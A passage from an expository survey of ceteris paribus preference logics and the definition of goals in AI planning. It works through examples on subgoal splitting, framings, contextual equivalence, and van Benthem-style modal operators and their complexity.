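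Another theorem is that if p entails q, then p ≥ q and q ≥ p both hold, whatever the agent prefers. For example, "high pay and short hours" entails "high pay". Comparing them would require an outcome in which the first is true and the second false. No such outcome exists, so both preference statements are true by default. Even someone who cares a great deal about her hours therefore weakly desires "high pay" over "high pay and short hours". She can express her actual preference only by comparing "high pay and short hours" with "high pay and long hours".

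By the same reasoning, every tautology and every contradiction is a desire, though never a strict one. Doyle and colleagues leave open whether any reasonable definition could avoid this. They regard relative desire as informative only when the propositions compared are logically independent.

Because of these default truths, relative desire is not transitive in general. Let p be "high pay" and q be "short hours". Since p entails "p or q", p ≥ (p ∨ q). Since q also entails "p or q", (p ∨ q) ≥ q. If transitivity held, everyone would desire high pay over short hours and, by the same argument with p and q exchanged, short hours over high pay. Someone who strictly prefers a job with low pay and short hours to one with high pay and long hours is a counterexample to the first conclusion. A program that reasons with these statements therefore has to check their logical form before chaining them.

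### Splitting a goal into subgoals

Planning programs often break a goal into parts and work on each part separately. In an AND/OR search, for example, the program solves "p and q" by solving both p and q, and "p or q" by solving either one. Doyle and colleagues asked whether these operations turn goals into other goals.

If two different atoms are both goals, then so are their conjunction and their disjunction. But a compound goal may have parts that are not goals. Doyle and colleagues give an example with four outcomes, which can stand for a traveller's bookings. Let p be "she has paid for a flight" and q be "she has paid for a hotel at the destination", and suppose neither payment is refundable.

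| Rank | Flight | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes |

"A flight and a hotel" is a goal because having both is better than any of the alternatives. "A flight" is not a goal, because it improves things if she has the hotel (rank 1 against rank 4) but makes them worse if she doesn't (rank 3 against rank 2). "A hotel" is not a goal either, because it improves things if she has the flight (rank 1 against rank 3) but makes them worse if she doesn't (rank 4 against rank 2).

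Suppose a program splits the traveller's goal into booking a flight and booking a hotel, and buys the flight first. If every hotel is then full, the program has achieved one of its two subgoals but left her worse off than if it had done nothing. A program that gives credit for each subgoal would count this as partial success. Splitting the goal does no harm if the program checks that both bookings are available before paying for either. The program could also treat the hotel as a goal once the flight is certain, because a hotel is then an improvement.

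Similarly, a disjunction can be a goal even though neither of its parts is. A traveller who needs a bed for one night may be happiest with a room in only one of two hotels, less happy with a room in both because she pays twice, and least happy with no room. Then "a room in the first hotel or the second" is a goal, but neither room is a goal by itself, because either one makes things worse if she already has the other. A program that treated each room as a goal would book both.

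Doyle and colleagues warn that a program that splits goals when it isn't valid to do so may make choices that conflict with the underlying preferences, or introduce assumptions that change those preferences without anyone noticing. Doyle and Wellman still accept splitting goals, but they advise designers to recognize the assumption they are making and, in some cases, deal with it explicitly. They compare splitting goals to looking for the "tallest smartest Patagonians", who need not be either the tallest or the smartest, though it is reasonable to start with the tallest and the smartest.

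### Why achieving a goal can make things worse

Even a goal that has no parts may not be worth achieving. Wellman and Doyle note that achieving a goal does not always raise expected utility, because the goal may be connected to other attributes by probability or by logic. Suppose that the monkey assigns these utilities to the four combinations of bananas and a slip:

| | No slip | Slip |
|---|---|---|
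| Bananas | 10 | −20 |
| No bananas | 0 | −30 |

Bananas add 10 whether or not the monkey slips, so "has bananas" is a strict goal. If the monkey stays on the floor, it gets no bananas and cannot slip, for a utility of 0. Suppose that climbing is certain to get the bananas but leads to a slip with probability s. The expected utility of climbing is

10(1 − s) − 20s = 10 − 30s

which is below 0 if s is greater than one third. With a one-in-two chance of slipping, for instance, the expected utility is −5. The goal holds the slip constant, while climbing makes a slip more likely.

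A logical connection can have the same effect without any uncertainty. Suppose a hiker wants to have climbed every peak in a range. If she has climbed the most dangerous one, it is better to have climbed the rest as well. If she hasn't, she can't have climbed them all, so there is no pair of outcomes to compare. "Has climbed every peak" is therefore a goal. But climbing every peak entails climbing the dangerous one, and she may reasonably think the danger outweighs the satisfaction.

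Haddawy and Hanks had suggested in 1990 limiting how much utility can vary among outcomes that meet a goal, and among those that miss it. Wellman and Doyle reply that with several goals or competing objectives, other features of the outcomes can make utility vary beyond any fixed limits. In the monkey's case, utilities range from −20 to 10 with bananas and from −30 to 0 without them. The slip changes utility by 30 points, while the bananas change it by only 10.

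Writing the utility function in two parts shows what the goal leaves out. For any goal γ and residual b, let h(b) be the utility of the outcome without γ, and let g(b) be the amount that γ adds:

- utility without γ: h(b)
- utility with γ: g(b) + h(b)

Then γ is a goal exactly when g(b) is at least 0 for every b. A planner can infer from the monkey's goal that g is never negative. To decide whether to climb, it also needs the size of g, which is 10, and the fall in h from 0 to −30 when the monkey slips. Some earlier planners gave each goal a fixed number of points, which amounts to making g constant. Wellman and Doyle accept that this is consistent with their definition but think it goes far beyond what people ordinarily mean by a goal.

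Wellman and Doyle (1992), in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, proposed a way to supply numerical utilities without listing one for every complete outcome. A designer specifies a *subutility function* for each attribute or small group of attributes, and the planner combines those relevant to the problem. In military transport, for example, one function might give the value of moving various types of cargo, and a separate relation might describe how to trade cost against delay.

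This requires a stronger condition than a ceteris paribus preference between definite outcomes. An attribute is *utility independent* of the others if preferences between gambles over that attribute, with the other attributes held fixed, do not depend on the values at which they are fixed. For two attributes with values x and y, if the first is utility independent of the second, the utility function has the form

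u(x, y) = g(y) · u₁(x) + h(y)

where u₁ is the subutility function for the first attribute and g(y) is always positive. The second attribute can change how much the first one matters, but it cannot change which gambles over the first one the agent prefers.

How much work remains depends on how much independence the designer can assume. If each attribute is utility independent of all the others, the planner can combine the subutility functions, but it may need on the order of 2ⁿ extra constants for n attributes, or about a thousand for ten attributes. If every group of attributes is also utility independent of the rest, the number of constants grows only in proportion to n. The designer doesn't have to check every group, because independence for two overlapping groups implies a slightly weaker form of independence for several others. For example, if pay and hours together are independent of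 everything else, and so are hours and place of work, then so are each of the three attributes alone, pay and place of work as a pair, and all three together.

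## How the description of outcomes changes what counts as a goal

A framing specifies what "everything else" includes, and the same outcomes can be framed in many ways. Whether a proposition is a goal can depend on the designer's framing, even if the agent's ranking of the outcomes doesn't change. Wellman and Doyle show this with an example in which p means "I am wearing a raincoat", q means "I am out in the rain" and r means "my dog has no fleas". All else equal, the speaker prefers her dog to have no fleas, and prefers not to be out in the rain. She prefers wearing a raincoat if she is out in the rain and not wearing one otherwise.

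### One ranking, three descriptions

Several rankings of the eight outcomes fit these preferences. In the following one, the fleas matter least.

| Rank | Raincoat (p) | Out in the rain (q) | No fleas (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | no | yes | yes |
| 8 | no | yes | no |

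The framing with attributes p, q and r is exact, because each of the eight combinations describes an outcome. Four pairs of outcomes differ only in p, the raincoat. The raincoat makes things worse in two pairs (3 against 1, and 4 against 2) and better in the other two (5 against 7, and 6 against 8), so neither p nor ¬p is a goal. Both ¬q and r are goals.

Wellman and Doyle then describe the same outcomes with the attributes p, r, "p and not q" and "not p and not q". Each outcome still has its own description, because one of the compound attributes is true when she is not in the rain, and both are false when she is. But p can no longer vary alone when she is not in the rain. For example, "p and not q" is true in outcome 3 and becomes false if she takes the raincoat off. The only pairs that still differ in p alone are 5 and 7, and 6 and 8, where she is in the rain. In both pairs, the outcome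 with the raincoat is better, so p is a strict goal.

This framing also makes "wearing a raincoat while out of the rain" a goal, although she dislikes wearing one unnecessarily. With p held true, the only alternative is wearing a raincoat in the rain, which is worse.

A mirror image of this framing describes outcomes using p, r, "p and q" and "not p and q". With these descriptions, p can vary alone only when she is out of the rain, so ¬p is the strict goal.

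| Attributes | Pairs that test the raincoat | Strict goal |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | 3–1, 4–2, 5–7, 6–8 | neither p nor ¬p |
| p, r, "p and not q", "not p and not q" | 5–7, 6–8 | p |
| p, r, "p and q", "not p and q" | 3–1, 4–2 | ¬p |

Wellman and Doyle call a framing *redundant* if the value of one attribute always follows from the values of the others. None of these three framings is redundant, so a rule against superfluous attributes would not exclude any of them. The two with compound attributes are inexact, however, because each has four attributes that allow sixteen combinations of values, and only eight of those describe an outcome.

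### Which goals survive a new description

Wellman and Doyle state two propositions about how far goals depend on framings. A framing φ *subsumes* a framing φ′ if any two outcomes that have the same residual in φ′ also have the same residual in φ. In other words, φ makes every comparison that φ′ makes, and perhaps others. The framing with p, q and r subsumes the other two in the table. By Proposition 1, if φ subsumes φ′, then:

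1. If γ is a goal in φ, it is also a goal in φ′.
2. If γ is a strict goal in φ′, then ¬γ is not a goal in φ.

Part 1 holds because every pair used to test γ under φ′ is also used under φ. Part 2 holds because γ is strictly better in at least one pair under φ′, and that pair also occurs under φ. Since p is a strict goal in one framing and ¬p is a strict goal in its mirror image, part 2 implies that neither can be a goal in the framing that subsumes both.

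Wellman and Doyle go too far when they add that an exact framing subsumes all others, so that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing. Let s be true when q and r are both true or both false. The attributes p, s and r also give an exact framing, but if r changes while s stays constant, q must change too. Testing "no fleas" in this framing therefore means comparing outcome 5 with 4 and outcome 3 with 6. In the first pair, she has to stand in the rain to have a dog without fleas, and outcome 4 is better. In the second pair, outcome 3 is better. So r is a goal in one exact framing but not in another. The claim does hold for framings that only drop comparisons, as the two with compound attributes do.

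Proposition 2 concerns cases like the raincoat, where neither γ nor ¬γ is a strict goal in an exact framing. Either γ makes no difference to preference in any framing, or one nonredundant framing makes γ a strict goal and another makes ¬γ a strict goal. The framing for γ assigns the same residual to two outcomes, a better one with γ and a worse one without it. Every other outcome gets its own residual, so γ is compared only within this pair. The framing for ¬γ is built the same way from a pair in which the better outcome lacks γ and the worse one has it.

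The proposition needs exactness, which Wellman and Doyle mention just before it but leave out of the statement. Suppose a framing gives each of the eight outcomes a different residual. Then no two outcomes are compared, so neither "out in the rain" nor its negation is a strict goal. But no framing could make "out in the rain" a strict goal for this person, since she ranks all four outcomes out of the rain above the other four.

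The same construction works for any two outcomes where only one has γ. So γ is a goal in every framing only if every outcome with γ is at least as good as every outcome without it, which is the absolute reading. "Not out in the rain" meets this condition because it is true in outcomes 1 to 4. "My dog has no fleas" does not, because outcome 2 is better than outcome 7.

Of the 254 propositions that are true in some of the eight outcomes and false in others, only seven are goals in every framing. These are the propositions "the outcome is one of the best k", for k from 1 to 7. They never conflict, because an outcome among the best three, for example, is also among the best four. A designer who accepts only goals that hold in every framing is therefore left with absolute goals, which cannot express trade-offs. The alternative is to accept that goals depend on the framing and to choose it carefully.

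### Restating the preference for a raincoat

Wellman and Doyle suggest three ways to restate a preference that reverses with circumstances.

The condition can be put into the goal. With the attributes "not q or p", "not p or q", q and r, the proposition "I am not out in the rain, or I am wearing a raincoat" becomes a goal. It is false only in outcomes 7 and 8, and its comparisons in this framing are 5 against 7 and 6 against 8. "I am not wearing a raincoat, or I am out in the rain" is also a goal, with comparisons of 1 against 3 and 2 against 4. Together, the two goals keep all four original comparisons about the raincoat.

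An exact framing cannot include "not q or p" as an attribute, because a two-valued attribute in an exact framing is true in exactly half of the outcomes, and this one is true in six of the eight. It is still a goal in every framing for the person in the table, since the two outcomes where it is false are the worst. Someone who would rather get soaked than have a dog with fleas would rank outcome 7 above outcome 6, and some framing would make the negation of "not q or p" a strict goal for her.

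To write this goal, the designer has to know that only rain reverses the preference. If she would also rather get wet than wear a raincoat in a heatwave, the goal needs another exception.

One option is to state the goal using a more fundamental attribute. Wellman and Doyle call "I am dry" a deeper expression of the preference for raincoats in the rain. In von Wright's terms, the preference for the raincoat is extrinsic, and dryness is the reason for it. But if raincoats always keep her dry and only rain makes her wet, "I am dry" is true in outcomes 1 to 6, so it is the same proposition as "not q or p".

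The new attribute becomes useful when the set of outcomes grows to include things such as umbrellas and leaking raincoats. A planner with the goal "I am dry" can then hand her an umbrella, which the original goal gave it no reason to do. This requires the designer to know why she wants the raincoat and the planner to know what keeps people dry. Dryness also doesn't explain why she prefers to go without a raincoat indoors, so the designer needs another attribute, such as comfort. Her preference for dryness may also depend on circumstances, since she may not want to stay dry at a swimming pool.

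The designer can make the goal conditional. If she keeps only the four outcomes in which she is out in the rain, p is a strict goal in the exact framing with attributes p and r. Doyle and colleagues build such conditions into their logic, where "p over q given r" compares only outcomes in which r is true. They interpret the condition as something the agent knows or as a limit on what is possible for the agent. Learning that she will be out in the rain can therefore make the raincoat a goal without changing her preferences.

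A weak conditional preference also holds under any stronger condition. If someone prefers a raincoat given rain, she weakly prefers one given rain and fleas. A strict preference may become indifference, because the stronger condition can exclude every outcome in which the raincoat was strictly better.

Adding a condition is safer than changing the framing because, as Doyle and Wellman point out, a condition affects which outcomes the agent considers but not what counts as otherwise equal. A condition therefore cannot overturn an unconditional goal. "A dog with fleas" is a strict goal in some framings, but no condition makes it one while p, q and r remain the attributes. Conditions can only resolve cases that were already open. Doyle and colleagues prove that if p is not desired over q, some condition makes q strictly desired over p, by restricting the agent to two outcomes in which the comparison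 fails.

The designer still has to know which condition matters, and the planner has to find out whether it holds. If there is a 40 per cent chance of rain, the goals "a raincoat given rain" and "no raincoat given no rain" don't determine whether someone going out should take one. That depends on how much they mind getting wet compared with carrying a raincoat they don't need.

### Linked attributes and missing attributes

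All three restatements assume that the designer already has a suitable list of attributes. A list can be unsuitable because its attributes can't vary separately or because it leaves something out.

Doyle and Wellman illustrate linked attributes with five kinds of people: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. Here, people are short exactly when they are fat. If someone prefers taller to shorter and thinner to fatter, each ceteris paribus, then tall ranks above medium for people of the same weight, and thin ranks above trim for people of the same height. These preferences don't determine how short and fat people compare with the rest, because nobody else in the set shares their height or their weight. Yet one would expect them to rank last, because they have the least preferred value of both attributes.

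Doyle and Wellman reply that the set must contain enough individuals, "real or fictitious", for transitivity to work. If the designer adds an imaginary short and trim person, tall and trim is at least as good as short and trim, which is at least as good as short and fat. But elsewhere in the same paper they write that an agent should not have to compare individuals that cannot exist. The imaginary person provides the missing step only if the stated preferences apply to her, and someone who has only compared real people may not have meant them to.

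Fictitious outcomes also help only with some links. One can imagine a short and trim person even if none exists, but not a person who has taken her raincoat off and is still wearing it out of the rain. Varying p alone would require such an outcome when "p and not q" is used as an attribute. The choice of attributes creates this link, and the designer can remove it by using q instead of "p and not q".

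A different problem arises if the designer leaves out the rain attribute and describes outcomes only by p and r. "Raincoat, no fleas" then covers outcomes 3 and 5, and "no raincoat, no fleas" covers outcomes 1 and 7. This violates Wellman and Doyle's definition of a framing, which requires a separate description for each outcome. But the program cannot detect the fault if its own set of outcomes has only these four descriptions.

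If the program learns her preferences on wet days, it will infer from her choice of outcome 5 over outcome 7 that the raincoat is a goal. On a dry day it will recommend outcome 3 over outcome 1, against her wishes. The program holds the fleas constant in both cases, but it cannot hold the weather constant. A missing attribute can lead a program to a definite but wrong answer, whereas linked attributes leave it without an answer, which a designer can notice and repair. Later work studies what happens when artificial agents optimise with some attributes missing.

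### Defining "everything else" by vocabulary

In von Wright's 1963 logic, the sentence letters in use determine which other things are held equal. Doyle and Wellman write that he "did not uncover or address the difficulties inherent in syntactic treatment" of what stays equal. They add that without a better account of equivalence, his logic supports only the simplest inferences, roughly those he gave himself.

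The first complaint is mostly fair to the 1963 book. Van Benthem and colleagues also describe its formalism as "almost purely syntactical", since the rules for rewriting a preference statement alone determine its meaning. Von Wright recognized that amplification must not use a letter that already occurs in the preference, but that restriction doesn't help anyone choose the letters.

The complaint applies less well to von Wright's 1972 paper, which Doyle and Wellman also cite. There he defines what stays equal in terms of possible worlds instead of formulas, but he still doesn't explain which states belong on his list of basic ones. Wellman and Doyle's theory of goals has a similar gap, because it defines framings but gives no way to choose among them.

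The complaint about inferences is weaker. Doyle and Wellman acknowledge that their earlier logic of relative desire was also syntactic, yet it yielded theorems such as amalgamation and refinement. A definition based on vocabulary can therefore support a good deal of reasoning once the vocabulary is fixed.

In that earlier logic, changing the atoms can change what stays equal, but rewording a sentence never does. A language with atoms p, s and r can express everything that a language with p, q and r can, since q is true exactly when s and r are both true or both false. But "no fleas" is a desire in the language with q and not in the language with s. Doyle and Wellman's 1994 theory avoids atoms by using a contextual equivalence, a rule for which outcomes count as otherwise equal, so the designer has to choose that rule instead of the atoms.

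Most people would say that q is a real respect in which outcomes differ and that s is a logician's trick. The definition of a framing does not capture this difference, so another criterion must. Hansson (2009), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, appeals to significance by requiring that the round and square tables in his example not "differ significantly" in other ways. He ended his list of those ways with "etc.", and his wife could complete it because she knew the living room and what tables are for, but a program has only the list it is given.

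In an earlier paper, *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), Hansson made this selection part of the formal theory. A *representation function* picks out the pairs of complete alternatives that are relevant for comparing p with q, and he suggested basing it on a similarity relation. For the fleas, the function should select outcomes 5 and 6, in both of which she is in the rain with a raincoat, and not outcomes 5 and 4, where the rain changes too.

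Counting differences does not give this result by itself, because the count depends on which attributes are listed. If the list is p, q and r, outcome 5 differs from outcome 6 in one attribute and from outcome 4 in two. If the list is p, s and r, the two counts are swapped. Doyle and colleagues mention a version of their logic that changes as few literals as possible, which would have the same problem. A similarity relation can justify choosing one description over another only if it rests on a judgement about which differences matter.

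A planner can base this judgement on what its actions change. Giving the dog a flea tablet indoors changes r and s but not q, so a planner that considers the tablet should use the list with q. If the only treatment is to wash the dog outside in the rain, that changes r and q but not s. The list with s then gives the more useful comparison, between outcome 4, where she stays out of the rain and the dog keeps its fleas, and outcome 5, where she stands in the rain and the dog loses its fleas.

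## Definitions of "other things equal" and "other things normal"

After choosing the attributes, a designer still needs a rule for which outcomes count as otherwise equal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several rules, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person's preferences.

Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white. There is one bottle of each on the table, she will drink from exactly one, and either bottle may be poisoned. This gives eight outcomes.

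| Bottles | She drinks red | She drinks white |
|---|---|---|
| neither poisoned | safe red | safe white |
| only the red poisoned | poisoned red | safe white |
| only the white poisoned | safe red | poisoned white |
| both poisoned | poisoned red | poisoned white |

Suppose a wine drinker cares only about what is in her glass. She ranks safe red first, safe white second, and poisoned red and poisoned white tied for last. Does she prefer red to white, other things being equal?

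Pairing each of the four red outcomes with each of the four white ones gives sixteen pairs. In *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010) treat a definition of "ceteris paribus" as a way of choosing which pairs count. They list the main definitions from least to most general, ending with the logic of van Benthem and colleagues, which they call a major step.

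| Definition | Pairs that count for the diner | Where the standard of equality comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reading | all 16 | no standard needed |
| Von Wright (1963) | the 4 pairs within a row | the sentence letters that the preference does not mention |
| Doyle and colleagues (1991) | the same 4 | the atoms that make no difference to the sentences compared |
| Doyle and Wellman (1994) | pairs that a chosen equivalence relation links | the designer, separately for each comparison |
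| Hansson (1996) | any selection of pairs | the modeller, who may rely on similarity |
| van Benthem and colleagues (2009) | pairs that agree on every formula in a list Γ | whoever states the preference |

On the absolute reading, the diner does not prefer red, because four of the sixteen pairs compare poisoned red with safe white. Von Wright's definition gives the same answer because of one pair, in which only the red bottle is poisoned. Yet most people would say she does prefer red. The last three definitions can give that result by holding constant whether the wine *in her glass* is poisoned, instead of the state of each bottle. Eight pairs then count, four with safe wine on both sides and four with poisoned, and red is at least as good in all of them.

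### Contextual equivalence

Doyle and Wellman's definition uses equivalence relations. An equivalence relation sorts outcomes into classes, and a ceteris paribus preference compares only outcomes in the same class. A *contextual equivalence* is a function η that assigns an equivalence relation to every set of propositions. Then p is weakly preferred to q if ω ≽ ω′ whenever:

1. p is true and q is false in ω;
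2. q is true and p is false in ω′;
3. ω and ω′ are equivalent under the relation that η assigns to the two propositions "p and not q" and "q and not p".

The first two conditions exclude outcomes in which p and q are both true. If p is true on both sides of a comparison, the comparison can only be about q.

The relation has to vary with the propositions because no single relation suits every comparison. The designer can compare red with white by holding the safety of the glass constant while the colour varies. If she compares a safe glass with a poisoned one, she has to let the safety vary, but she can hold the colour constant.

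If η makes every outcome equivalent only to itself, no outcome with red is compared with one with white, so "red over white" and "white over red" are both true by default. If η makes all outcomes equivalent, the definition becomes the absolute reading. Between these extremes, a relation that links fewer outcomes makes a weak preference easier to satisfy, because fewer pairs could refute it.

Bienvenu and colleagues note that Doyle and Wellman give no specific way of choosing the relation. Few laws of preference hold for every choice of relation. Contraposition does but transitivity does not, so Doyle and Wellman also describe contextual equivalences with more structure. Under one such property, *additivity*, the relation for two sets of propositions together contains the relations for each set and whatever follows by chaining them. For example, one relation might link outcomes that differ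 at most in which wine the diner drinks, and another those that differ at most in the state of the red bottle. When a comparison involves both, additivity lets both vary while the white bottle stays as it is.

Together with two other properties, additivity makes the relations behave much like those of separate attributes. Doyle and Wellman report that preferences then obey a dominance principle: if p is preferred to q both when r is true and when r is false, then p is preferred to q, provided that r concerns different respects from p and q. Transitivity also holds in various cases. For suitably independent propositions, anything preferred to a goal is then also a goal. Doyle and Wellman left the proofs to a longer paper.

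### Selecting pairs one by one

Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* changes both what is compared and which comparisons count. It replaces possible worlds with *contextually complete alternatives*. These can leave some questions open, but if one alternative contains a sentence, every other must contain either that sentence or its negation. The diner's alternatives state which wine she drinks and whether each bottle is poisoned, but they can all omit the weather.

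He also repairs the expansion principle for cases where one statement includes the other. Suppose the diner says that a safe red is better than a red. Doyle and Wellman's definition, like their earlier logic, makes both this and its reverse true by default. Hansson instead compares p/q with q/p, where p/q means "p and not q", unless q follows from p in the context, in which case p/q is p. If p is "safe red" and q is "red", then p/q is "safe red" and q/p is "red but not safe", so the diner is comparing a safe red with a poisoned one. Bienvenu and colleagues cite a similar example of his, which compares "I work hard and earn a lot of money" with "I work hard".

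A pair of alternatives is a *representation* of the comparison between p and q if p/q is true in the first alternative and q/p is true in the second. p is weakly preferred to q if the first alternative is at least as good as the second in every pair that the representation function f selects.

The pairs that f selects need not come from an equivalence relation, so f is less restricted than η. Suppose that a difference of one degree in serving temperature is too small to matter. A red at 16 degrees then counts as otherwise equal to a white at 17, and the white at 17 to a red at 18. An equivalence relation containing these pairs would also make the reds at 16 and 18 degrees equivalent, and more such steps could make a chilled wine equivalent to a boiling one. A representation function can select only the close pairs. This fits Hansson's remark about round and square tables that do not "differ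 significantly", since small differences can add up to a significant one.

This freedom also lets f support almost any conclusion. If f selects only the pair in which just the red bottle is poisoned, the diner prefers white to red. Some further principle, such as Hansson's appeal to similarity, must determine which pairs are relevant.

### A list of what stays constant

Van Benthem and colleagues put the standard into the preference statement, as a set of formulas Γ. Two outcomes w and v agree on Γ, written w ≡Γ v, if each formula in Γ has the same truth value in both.

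For the diner, let a mean "the red bottle is poisoned", b "the white bottle is poisoned" and g "the wine in her glass is poisoned". If Γ is {a, b}, the four pairs within rows count. If Γ is {g}, the eight pairs with equally safe glasses count. Γ can be {g} because it can contain compound formulas, and g is true when she drinks red and a is true, or when she drinks white and b is true. Von Wright's amplification holds the unmentioned letters constant, here a and b, and cannot hold g constant instead.

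The logic is a *modal* one, which means that it has operators for what is true in other outcomes than the current one. Its central operator has this truth condition:

⟨Γ⟩≤φ is true at w if and only if there is an outcome v such that v ≽ w, w ≡Γ v, and φ is true at v.

In words, φ is true in some outcome that is at least as good as this one and agrees with it on Γ. The operator ⟨Γ⟩< is the same except that the other outcome must be strictly better, and ⟨Γ⟩ without a sign ignores the ranking. Square brackets replace "some" with "every", so [Γ]<φ means that φ is true in every strictly better outcome that agrees with this one on Γ. If Γ is the empty set ∅, the outcomes don't have to agree on anything.

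Suppose that only the red bottle is poisoned and the diner has drunk from it. Then ⟨{a, b}⟩<(she drinks white) is true, because with the same two bottles she could have had a safe glass of white. But ⟨{g}⟩<(she drinks white) is false, because no outcome with a poisoned glass is better than this one.

A general preference for red over white combines two operators:

[∅](red → [Γ]<¬white)

No outcome with white is strictly better than an outcome with red that agrees with it on Γ. If the diner's ranking covers all pairs of outcomes, it follows that every outcome with red is at least as good as every outcome with white that agrees with it on Γ. This condition is necessary because Van Benthem and colleagues prove that, if the ranking can leave some pairs unranked, their basic language cannot express that every outcome of one kind is at least as good as every outcome of another.

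Replacing [Γ]< with [Γ]≤ gives their strict preference, which requires red to be strictly better in every comparison. The diner fails this test even when Γ is {g}, because the two poisoned wines tie. With the same eight pairs, she strictly prefers red in Doyle and Wellman's sense, which requires only that "red over white" holds and "white over red" does not. A program that translates strict preferences from one theory to the other can therefore make errors.

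### Finite lists

Van Benthem and colleagues show that if Γ is finite, the new operators can be written out in the basic language. When Γ is {a, b}, for instance, ⟨Γ⟩≤φ splits into four cases, one for each row of the diner's table. The first is "neither bottle is poisoned, and some outcome at least as good has neither bottle poisoned and φ true". A list of n formulas needs 2ⁿ cases, so ten formulas need 1,024.

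They also give a complete set of axioms for finite lists, so that every formula true in all models of the logic has a proof. Besides the usual axioms for each operator, there are thirteen. Five of these connect "better", "at least as good" and "somewhere", and have counterparts in the logic without lists. The other eight govern the lists:

- **Agreement.** If φ is in Γ, then ⟨Γ⟩φ → φ and ⟨Γ⟩¬φ → ¬φ. If a is on the diner's list and some outcome that agrees on the list has the red bottle poisoned, then it is poisoned here too.
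- **Shortening the list.** If Γ is part of Γ′, then ⟨Γ′⟩φ → ⟨Γ⟩φ. Outcomes that agree on a longer list also agree on a shorter one.
- **Lengthening the list.** φ ∧ ⟨Γ⟩(α ∧ φ) → ⟨Γ ∪ {φ}⟩α, and the same with ¬φ in place of φ. If φ is true both here and in an outcome that agrees on Γ, then that outcome also agrees on the list with φ added.

The axioms for shortening and lengthening each have two more versions, for "at least as good" and for "better". Lengthening lets us build a claim about a long list from claims about shorter ones.

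The same notation covers some ideas from game theory. Suppose a poisoner poisons one of the two bottles and wants the diner to drink from it. A player's choice is a *best response* if no other choice would have been better for that player, given what the other player did. In the logic, this means that no outcome with the same action by the other player is strictly better for that player. A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which every player's choice is a best response. None of the four outcomes here is a Nash equilibrium, because whenever the diner drinks poison she would rather have taken the other bottle, and whenever she doesn't, the poisoner would rather have poisoned the bottle she chose.

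Van Benthem and colleagues also distinguish learning something from adding it to the list of what stays constant. If the diner learns that the red bottle is poisoned, two rows of her table disappear. If she adds a to Γ, all eight outcomes remain, but she no longer compares outcomes in which the red bottle is poisoned with outcomes in which it is safe.

Listing explicitly what is held constant matters in longer arguments because, trivial cases aside, strict preference in this logic is transitive only if the list stays the same throughout. If each statement instead holds constant whatever it doesn't mention, as von Wright's do, the list changes from one premise to the next. Van Benthem and colleagues give a counterexample in which transitivity fails for this reason.

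Bienvenu and colleagues built a simpler logic on the same idea, in which a preference statement has two sides and a list. One person's statements can have different lists. The diner, for example, could say:

1. A safe glass is strictly better than a poisoned one, with nothing held constant.
2. Red is at least as good as white, with g held constant.

Together these statements imply that safe red is at least as good as safe white, safe white is strictly better than poisoned red, and poisoned red is at least as good as poisoned white. The first statement is an absolute preference, which is reasonable here because the diner would not accept poison for the sake of anything else in the example. Bienvenu and colleagues translate several existing formalisms into this logic, including conditional preference networks.

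Holding things constant makes reasoning harder. Bienvenu and colleagues consider two tasks: checking whether a set of statements is consistent, and checking whether it implies that one outcome is better than another. Both are PSPACE-complete, so a program can do them with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The tasks are just as hard in von Wright's 1963 logic, though his own procedure needs exponential memory. In van Benthem and colleagues' full logic, checking consistency is at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME, a class that most computer scientists believe contains harder problems than PSPACE does. Both tasks are tractable, however, when the statements hold nothing constant and each side of every statement is a conjunction of literals.

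### Infinite lists

"Everything else" may have no finite list, so van Benthem and colleagues also considered infinite Γ. Their completeness proof doesn't work in this case, because it adds the formulas of Γ one at a time and never finishes. The translation into cases still exists, but only in a language that allows infinitely long formulas.

An infinite list also adds expressive power. Let Γ contain the statements "there is a better outcome than this one", "there is a chain of two successively better outcomes", "there is a chain of three", and so on. Suppose that some outcome v is better than w and agrees with w on all of these. The first statement is true at w because of v, so it is also true at v. Some outcome is therefore better than v, which gives w a chain of two. The second statement is then true at w, and so at v, and repeating this step gives w chains of every finite length. The existence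 of such a v, which a single formula with this list can express, therefore requires infinitely many outcomes.

The logic with infinite lists and a "strictly better" operator therefore lacks the *finite model property*, which means that every formula that can be true is true in some finite model. As a result, a program cannot always test whether a formula can be true by searching through finite models. Van Benthem and colleagues left open whether the property holds if the logic has only "at least as good", and how to give axioms for infinite lists directly, without translating them into infinitely long formulas.

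### Similarity and least change

In Bienvenu and colleagues' summary, Hansson's similarity proposal compares only pairs of outcomes that are maximally similar. The outcomes do not have to agree completely on a list. Suppose similarity for the diner is the number of agreements on a, b and g. Then exactly two pairs agree fully, the one in which neither bottle is poisoned and the one in which both are. Red is at least as good in both pairs, so she prefers it.

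This matches what most people would say about her taste. But the rule leaves out the two rows in which only one bottle is poisoned, which are the only ones where her choice of colour decides whether she drinks poison. A waiter who knows only that she prefers red in this sense should therefore check the bottles before pouring it.

Theories of counterfactuals measure similarity from one starting point. According to David Lewis, "if p had been true, q would have been true" holds if q is true in the p-worlds most similar to the actual one. Suppose the diner drank the white and only the red bottle was poisoned. To imagine her drinking the red instead, we could keep the poison in the bottle and let her glass be poisoned, or keep her glass safe and remove the poison from the bottle. Each option changes just one of a, b and g, so counting changes doesn't show which world is more similar to the actual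 one. Yet most people would readily say that the red would have poisoned her.

In *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning*, Girard and Triplett (2016) approach this kind of problem through the philosopher Kit Fine's objection to Lewis. In Fine's example, President Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world in which he presses it and a tiny miracle stops the launch is much more like the actual world than one devastated by war, so Fine concluded that Lewis's theory makes the counterfactual false.

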